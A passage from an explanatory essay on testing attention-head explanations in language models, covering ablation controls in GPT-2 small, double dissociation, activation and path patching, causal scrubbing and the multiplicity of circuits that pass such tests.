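Heads can pass all these tests and still be important for almost everything the model does. Huang therefore compared how much removing a candidate raised the loss, on average, on copying and on the sums. The increase was 0.139 nats larger on copying, but it was still about 0.273 nats on the sums, two thirds as much as on copying.

The difference averaged 0.011 nats across 1,000 random sets of heads, but it varied widely, and about 77 sets reached 0.139 nats. The resulting p = 0.078 is suggestive at best. Huang had committed in advance to doing one larger run, with 500 prompts per task, and reporting the result whatever it was. Ablating the candidate heads again damaged copying far more than either control did, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, with p = 0.274. These results are good evidence that GPT-2 small needs these heads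 for copying, but little evidence that it needs them for copying *in particular*.

The sums were a poor comparison task, however. GPT-2 small can't do them, so an ablation can only change the low probability it gives the right number. The same change in logits also affects the loss differently on the two tasks. Lowering the right token's logit by 1 raises the loss by 0.67 nats if the token's probability starts at 44%, but by 1.00 nat if it starts near zero. This makes the heads look less specific to copying than they may be. A fairer comparison would be a task without repeated text that the model does about as well as copying.

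*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed heads and larger components one at a time to see whether this harmed a model's comprehension and production differently. It used graded scores and accounted for how much each removal changed the model's predictions overall. It still withdrew its index of which components mattered more for which ability, because the index depended on the scales of the two scores.

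Huang repeated the whole procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with six layers and 72 heads:

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy on sums | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correlation of faulty and correct effects | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Candidates' cost on copying (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads' cost on copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Layer-matched heads' cost on copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
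| Candidates' cost on copying minus sums | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| p for that difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

Ablating the candidate heads in DistilGPT2 raised the loss by only about 0.094 nats on the sums, so their effect was clearly larger on copying. The test can therefore detect a large enough difference between the tasks, despite the weaknesses of the comparison task.

### Why were the induction heads missing?

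None of the five candidate heads for Huang's copying task is among the five heads of GPT-2 small with the strongest induction patterns in Wang's study, although the task seems well suited to induction heads. Those five induction heads are in the sixth, seventh and eighth layers. Removing all of them destroyed most of the copying gain, while the median matched control destroyed only 0.5%.

Wang removed the five heads together, using mean ablation on long blocks of random tokens. Huang removed one head at a time, using zero ablation and four words. In Huang's prompts, the answer is always the fourth word, and the only one of the four that hasn't yet been repeated. A model could use either clue to find "home" without matching "ran" to its earlier occurrence.

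If these differences don't fully explain the mismatch, one explanation is that ablating the candidates damaged the model generally. The increase in loss on the sums when the candidates were ablated fits this, and zero ablation may have added to the damage. But not every early head would cause such damage, because ablating other heads in the same layers raised the loss by an average of only 0.051 nats.

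A second possibility is that the early candidates perform a step that many tasks need. Wang analyzed the weights and found that the first two layers consist mostly of "broadcasting" heads, whose output many later heads can use. Such a head could contribute to copying without being specific to it. This wouldn't explain the candidate in the last layer, since there are no later heads to use its output.

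A third possible explanation is backup, where the remaining induction heads compensate when one is removed. An early head with no substitute would then rank above them when heads are removed one at a time. Removing Wang's five heads together on Huang's prompts would test this directly. More than one of these explanations could be true.

Neuroscientists have terms for part of this problem. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) defines an instructive brain area as one that provides information the task's computation uses, and a permissive area as one that is needed only because it keeps another area working normally, for example by sending it a steady signal. The distinction came from work on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region disrupted their song, but after researchers destroyed the region, the birds sang normally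 again within about two days. Bell and Bultitude explain that activity in a second region, which received signals from the first, had also returned to normal by then.

An ablated model never recovers in this way, because its weights stay fixed. Mean ablation is a rough substitute, since it keeps the head's average output. If zeroing one of Huang's candidate heads hurts copying but mean ablation doesn't, the head's role is probably closer to permissive. Huang suggests mean ablation as a check but didn't run it.

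More overlap between the two lists of heads wouldn't have settled the question either. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) removed sets of heads to make models' answers resemble the speech of people with language disorders. The sets it found on two different tasks shared more heads than chance would predict, but removing only the shared heads never produced the impairment on either task.

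### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long tried to separate specific from general damage by comparing the effects of two lesions on two tasks. A lesion that impairs one ability but not another produces a single dissociation. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, point out that a single dissociation can't show whether the damage was specific, because general damage may affect one ability more than the other. A double dissociation adds a second lesion with the opposite effect. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

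The example below uses invented numbers to show what a double dissociation might look like for attention heads. The second task is choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

| Heads removed | Rise in loss on copying | Rise in loss on verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Set 2 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The two rows together show that the removals did different kinds of damage, whereas the first row alone could simply mean that copying is the more fragile task. If the removals had done the same kind of damage in different amounts, and more damage always meant a higher loss on both tasks, then the more damaging removal would have the higher loss on both. Instead, removing set 1 gives the higher loss on copying, and removing set 2 gives the higher loss on the verb task.

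Huang tested only one set of candidates, so even a clear result would have shown only a single dissociation. *Translation Heads* (2026) comes closer to a double dissociation in Gemma-3-12B, a much larger model. In English-to-French translation, removing 1% of the heads, chosen for their role in setting the output language, made the model mix French with other languages. Removing 1% chosen for their role in conveying meaning left the output in French but lost some of the content.

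The argument fails if further damage can improve performance. Zavaglia and colleagues describe the Sprague effect, in which damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs sight, and a second lesion in the superior colliculus on the other side partly restores it. Removing heads can also improve a model's predictions, as it did for some of Huang's random sets. Zavaglia and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, one would have to test every combination of intact and damaged regions. The eight regions they studied in each hemisphere have 256 combinations, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have far too many to test.

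A double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has a separate part for each task. According to *Systemic neuropsychology*, classical work showed that double dissociations can arise in networks whose functions are spread over many units. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* took a model of human memory with no separate verbal and spatial parts and fitted it to a double dissociation between verbal and spatial tasks. It did so mainly by changing which features of the items the model encoded.

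The choice of tasks can also make a component look more specialized than it is. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated an old computer chip and removed its transistors one at a time to see which of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game, but transistors perform basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't particular to any game. With other games, different transistors would probably have looked specific to one game. Calling a head "specific to copying" likewise means only that it mattered more for copying than for the other tasks in the experiment.

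### One model or many?

Huang varied the random seeds for the prompts and control sets but used the same trained GPT-2 throughout. Testing more prompts makes the result for that model more precise, but it can't show whether another training run would produce similar heads. Models can learn quite different solutions from the same data, as Li and colleagues' bracket models did, though those also differed in depth and training settings.

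Researchers shouldn't expect head numbers to match across training runs, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads along with all their weights doesn't change what the model computes. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole selection procedure in each model and compare what the selected heads do. Huang did this with DistilGPT2, but comparing two related models gives little evidence about how much results vary between runs.

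### A procedure for testing a head

1. Choose the main task, the comparison task and the score before measuring any head. The model should do about equally well on both tasks, and the comparison task shouldn't need the ability under study.
2. Check on a small model that the code removes only the chosen head.
3. Run the intact model on both tasks. If accuracy is near 0% or 100%, use log-probability or a difference between logits.
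4. Split the prompts in half. Choose heads on one half and report their effects on the other, then repeat the measurement on prompts with a different template.
5. Draw many control sets with the same number of heads in each layer, leaving out the candidates. Ablate them in exactly the same way as the candidates, and report the spread of their effects as well as the average. A hundred sets are enough for a p-value as low as 0.01.
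6. Run the same ablations on the comparison task and on ordinary text. Check whether the difference between tasks is larger for the candidates than for the control sets.
7. Look for a second set of heads that matters more for the comparison task than for the main one.
8. Repeat the test with mean ablation, and remove the candidates together as well as one at a time.
9. If other training runs of the model are available, repeat everything from step 3 in each of them, choosing the heads anew.

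## What does ablation leave untested, and which experiments test it?

A well-controlled ablation shows that a model's behaviour depends on a head, but not what the head computes. Huang ranks claims about a component in five steps: correlation, decodability (its activations contain the relevant information), an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role. Removing Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small harmed copying more than removing matched controls did, which supports only the third step. Establishing a mechanistic role requires other kinds of experiment.

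### Two accounts of one head

Take the text "red fox ran home . red" again. At the last position, a second-layer head puts 97% of its weight on "fox" and adds 5.8 to the logit of "fox". Here are two ways this could happen:

- By K-composition, the key at "fox" contains the previous word, "red". The query contains the current word, also "red", so the two match.
- By Q-composition, an earlier head has found the first "red" and fetched its position, 1. The query contains the next position, 2, and matches the key there.

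Both accounts predict the same attention pattern and the same output on every text, so ablating the head must give the same result whichever is true. This holds no matter what replaces the output or how many control heads the researcher tests.

To distinguish K-composition from Q-composition, we could run the model on "blue fox ran home . blue", save the head's query at the last position, and insert it into the run on the original text. If the head uses K-composition, the inserted query contains "blue", which matches none of the keys, and the weight on "fox" falls to 17%. If it uses Q-composition, the query still contains position 2, and the weight stays at 97%.

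Other rival accounts predict different outputs on some texts. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes "parroting", in which a head attends to earlier words that tend to recur, whatever the current word is. A parroting head might also attend to "fox" in the example. If the last word were "ran", an induction head would attend to "home", but a parroting head would still attend to "fox". Ablation can distinguish these accounts only if the researcher includes texts where their predictions differ and checks which logits change.

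### Replacing the attention pattern

One test replaces a head's attention pattern with the pattern that the explanation predicts. If the explanation is right about where the head attends, the loss should hardly change. Ablation provides the scale:

share recovered = (loss with head ablated − loss with predicted pattern) / (loss with head ablated − intact loss)

For example, if the intact loss is 3.00 nats, ablation raises it to 3.20 and the predicted pattern gives 3.07, the explanation recovers 65% of the 0.20-nat increase.

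Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried this in two-layer attention-only models. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one token back recovered 99%. For the induction head, the researchers used a simple rule, under which it attended to the first token of the text and to any token that followed an exact earlier copy of the current one. This recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row to the rule, as in "A B C … A B", recovered another 10%.

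The 99% means that the head's exceptions to attending one token back hardly affect the loss, not that there are none. Redwood found such exceptions in a later study of a two-layer model. In "I've", for instance, the previous-token head skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I".

The result for the induction head is more informative than ablation alone. It shows that a one-sentence rule accounts for most of the value of the head's attention pattern, and that about a quarter remains unexplained after the refinement. But the test leaves the head's OV circuit in place and bypasses whatever produces the pattern. It can't distinguish K-composition from Q-composition, since both predict the same pattern.

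### Reading the weights

Weights can show how a head produces its pattern and what it would write, without running the model on any text. For a head that takes its input straight from the embeddings, the table

M = E W_OV W_U

gives the effect of attending to each token on every logit. E is the matrix of token embeddings. A copying head should raise the logit of whatever it attends to, but the table is far too large to check by eye.

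Elhage and colleagues therefore use eigenvalues. A mixture of tokens v is an eigenvector of M if v M = λ v, so attending to the mixture changes the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions. If the eigenvalue λ is positive, attending to the mixture raises its own logits, as copying requires. They summarize the eigenvalues by dividing their sum by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and about 0 for a random matrix. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model counted as copying heads.

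The same test works for matching. In the K-composition account, the attention score depends on E W_QK Pᵀ Eᵀ, where P is the OV matrix of the previous-token head. Positive eigenvalues of this matrix mean that tokens tend to match themselves. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had extremely positive eigenvalues for both copying and matching, which supports the account. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this evidence was circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition, but strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues.

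Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying, however. Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, and attending to them has these effects:

| Word attended to | Change in logit of "red" | Change in logit of "fox" |
|---|---|---|
| red | −1 | +2 |
| fox | −3 | +4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the head gets a perfect score, yet attending to "red" makes "red" less likely. Elhage and colleagues regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying on average, but not proof. They also found heads in slightly larger models that copy gender, number or tense from nearby words, and it isn't clear whether the definition should include them.

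Errors in weight calculations can also go unnoticed. The bug that hid some of the composition in their two-layer model came from rearranging a matrix product in a way that preserves its eigenvalues but not the norm they wanted. Even a correct calculation doesn't show how much the model's predictions depend on the head, since other heads may do the same job.

### Patching between paired texts

Like counterfactual ablation, activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a second, closely matched text, but it is used to find out what information the output carries. If the two texts differ in only one respect and the prediction changes, later components must be using information about that difference.

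Wang and colleagues used this to study the two induction heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", these heads act at the second "John" and attend to "went". Ordinary induction would raise the logit of "went", which doesn't help the model choose "Mary". Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads instead pass on the *position* of the first "John", as do two other heads that attend to the first "John" directly. Later heads could use this position to steer the name-movers away from it.

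They tested the idea by patching in the four heads' outputs from sentences that changed either the position information or the repeated name. Changing the position information reduced the right name's lead at least 88% as much as patching the later heads did, while changing only the name reduced it less than 8% as much. The two induction heads pass the standard tests of prefix matching and copying on random tokens, so someone relying on those tests would label them correctly but misunderstand what they do in this task.

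How an experimenter changes a head's input can affect the conclusion. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting one head's input with noise lowered this to 82.5%, but giving the head the input from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that a number is present, but not which number. Someone who tried only noise might have concluded that the head carries the number's value.

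Path patching makes the intervention narrower by changing a component's output along only some of its routes. Suppose a first layer f and a second layer g produce

y = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

The output of f reaches y directly and also through g. To separate the routes, write each occurrence of x as a separate input:

y = x₀ + f(x₁) + g(x₂ + f(x₃))

Putting a different text into x₃ alone changes what g receives from f, but not the direct effect of f. Wang and colleagues used path patching to change what four heads contributed to the name-movers' queries, and the name-movers then attended more to the repeated name. This shows that the four heads help by reducing the name-movers' attention to that name. Ablating the four heads would have changed their effects along all routes at once.

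### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating a component tests whether it is necessary. To test sufficiency, researchers keep only the components in the proposed explanation, usually called a circuit, and ablate everything else. Neither property implies the other. In the minimal induction circuit, the previous-token head is necessary but can't do induction alone. If there are two previous-token heads, either is enough to complete the circuit, so neither is necessary.

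When Wang and colleagues kept their 26 heads and replaced the outputs of the others with averages, the right name's lead was 87% of its original 3.56 logits. They left all the MLPs in place, so this tested only the heads. The model couldn't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

A smaller circuit did even better. It left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit, and its lead was within 0.1 logits of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. But it was clearly less complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a tiny example of how this can happen. Two components, A and B, each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and so does B alone, so testing sufficiency can't choose between them. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help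 either, because they are the same size. Setting A to a value that it wouldn't normally have does help:

| Components kept | X = 1, A set to 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The full model gives 1 in both cases, so only the circuit with both components passes.

Wang and colleagues' test of completeness uses the same idea. They removed the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model, then checked whether the two still performed alike. They did when the set was random or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original lead. The 26 heads are therefore nearly sufficient, but the explanation leaves out something that matters once certain heads are removed.

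*MechRL* (2026) recommends two other checks for circuits found by automated search. Ablating the circuit from the full model should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should fail to reproduce it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

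A good explanation should also predict mistakes. Since the model detects the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a third mention of "John" instead gave an error rate of only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of these texts without knowing the circuit.

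### Testing the whole explanation

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood researchers introduced in 2022, tests all of an explanation's implications at once. It replaces activations with ones from other texts that the explanation treats as equivalent, and checks whether the behaviour survives. For example, if the key at "fox" depends only on the preceding word, "red", the behaviour should survive when that key is replaced with one from the same position in any other text where "red" comes just before it.

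Redwood applied this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, including one previous-token head and two induction heads in total. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. The intact model's loss was 0.160. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other texts raised the loss to 0.213, leaving a difference of 0.053 to explain.

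In the simple account, the induction heads' queries depend only on the current token, their keys only on the previous-token head, and their values only on the token they attend to. Redwood replaced everything that should be irrelevant under this account, first for queries, keys and values separately and then for all three together. The table gives the share of the 0.053 that each version recovered. Each row adds to the one above.

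| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| First-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads act as if they always attend to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
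| The previous-token head has some exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Each claim of the simple account recovered at least half of the loss when tested alone, but together they recovered only about a third. The induction heads must therefore use more paths than the simple account includes. When Redwood described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the original work on induction heads, they predicted the results roughly correctly.

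The percentages alone aren't enough to rank explanations. A vaguer explanation that put no restrictions on several first-layer heads recovered 91%, more than the final row, because it ruled out less. An explanation that treated every path as important would rule out nothing and recover 100%.

Averaging losses before comparing them can also hide errors. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 on each of two tokens, and replacing the induction heads' outputs raises both to 3. An explanation that gives losses of 1.5 and 2.5 is wrong by 0.5 on each token, half the error of having no explanation, but it seems to recover 100% because the errors cancel in the average. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute differences, and point out that Wang and colleagues' 87% could have the same problem.

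They used path patching to test much the same explanation on what appears to be the same model, with this stricter measure and ordinary web text. The simple explanation accounted for 28.2%. Letting first-layer heads contribute more information about the relevant tokens raised this to 48.6%, and matching longer sequences raised it to 55.2%.

They then examined tokens where the explanation still failed and found that one of the induction heads was also parroting. The explanation accounted for about 76% of that head's effect where induction was useful, but only 46% where copying any earlier token was useful. Including the paths needed for parroting raised the overall figure to 73.5%. Both rival accounts were therefore true of this head, and they found the missing part only by testing the whole explanation.

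### When several explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether these criteria leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network that passed every test that swapped internal values.

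These networks were not transformers, and a network trained on a single trivial task has a lot of spare capacity. Training the networks on more tasks reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. But making the networks larger increased the number, so there is no obvious reason for the problem to disappear in language models.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in GPT-2. They searched for circuits that could identify the indirect object with everything else set to zero, and penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, but both chose the right name every time. They conclude that GPT-2 contains many distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use.

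The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that many circuits pass the test. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 left 93% of the second in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should have done better. The two circuits share 96 connections, about twice as many as two random selections of the same sizes would share, and these connections may be essential.

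Chen and colleagues intersected many such circuits and obtained one with only three connections that still chose correctly 86.7% of the time. It runs from the embeddings through the first MLP to the values of a single head, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head *lowers* the logits of names it attends to, which makes the right name less likely in the intact model. The three-connection circuit probably works by counting how often each name appears. With no input to its queries or keys, the head attends equally to every position. It therefore lowers the logit of the repeated name more than that of the name that appears once, which leaves the right name with the higher logit.

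If so, the circuit is sufficient for the test but doesn't describe how GPT-2 normally does the task. The texts that Wang and colleagues designed to confuse the model could expose the difference. Each name occurs twice in these texts, so counting can't distinguish them, but GPT-2 small still chose correctly about 77% of the time.

Stricter scoring also reduces the number of circuits that pass. With a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits for this task overlapped by 6% when they only had to get the name right, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

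Another criticism is that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit works. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. They scored each circuit by how closely its probabilities matched the intact model's, and checked how often it gave the intact model's answers on new prompts. Across four automated search methods, the circuit that gave those answers less often scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs. The rate could depend heavily on what replaced the ablated activations. On a task about comparing years, with circuits made by editing a known one, this happened in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zeros.

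Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent errors, and restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of them. This suggests that the altered conditions contributed to the errors. However, their check on new prompts also used resampling to replace everything outside the circuit, so it is another imperfect test and doesn't directly show the right mechanism. Some disagreement is also normal, because a small change in probabilities can change the top answer while a larger one doesn't.

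*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) likewise found that different defensible analysis choices led to circuits that weren't functionally interchangeable. Broader conclusions may be more stable. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) contrasts such results with earlier work in which circuits' coarse structure stayed consistent across training and model sizes.

### How much testing is enough?

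There is a good case that the weights of a one-layer attention-only model already explain every head. Elhage and colleagues argue that nothing about such a model's algorithm remains mysterious, and compare it to a giant linear regression whose weights anyone can read. A head's two tables determine what it does on any text, so one could calculate the effect of ablating it from them. Elhage and colleagues also accept that nobody could keep billions of entries in mind, and that a head may have a weight of zero for some token only because another head handles it.

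In two-layer models, reading the weights correctly identified K-composition with a previous-token head, but causal scrubbing showed that this simple account left out a lot. In models with MLPs, the exact expansion is no longer available, so hypotheses from reading the weights need to be tested with experiments.

Ablation is a sensible minimum test for claims that a behaviour depends on a head, and it takes little enough compute to run on every head. A second view requires every claim about a head to pass this test. Kadem and Zheng's argument that only an intervention can show whether a head drives a behaviour is close to this view. The requirement is too strict for claims about what a head writes. GPT-2 small's name-movers copy names, but removing them has little effect because backup heads compensate. Relying on ablation alone would mean rejecting a true description of what the name-movers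 write.

On the third view, only a test of the whole explanation counts. The induction results are the best argument for this view, since attention patterns, weights and ablations had all supported an account that recovered only 35%. But passing such a test doesn't prove an explanation true, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept that path patching can't reject every false one, partly because errors may be rare or lie outside the tested texts.

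Part of the disagreement is about what the simple account claims. Elhage and colleagues presented it as the minimal way to build an induction head and noted that real ones can be more complicated. The 35% is compatible with that, but it refutes the stronger claim that the simple account fully explains these heads.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Two incompatible circuits can be equally useful if they give the same results on the texts and interventions that matter. But if the question is which computation the trained model performs, and both circuits pass the existing tests, the next experiment has to be one for which they predict different results.
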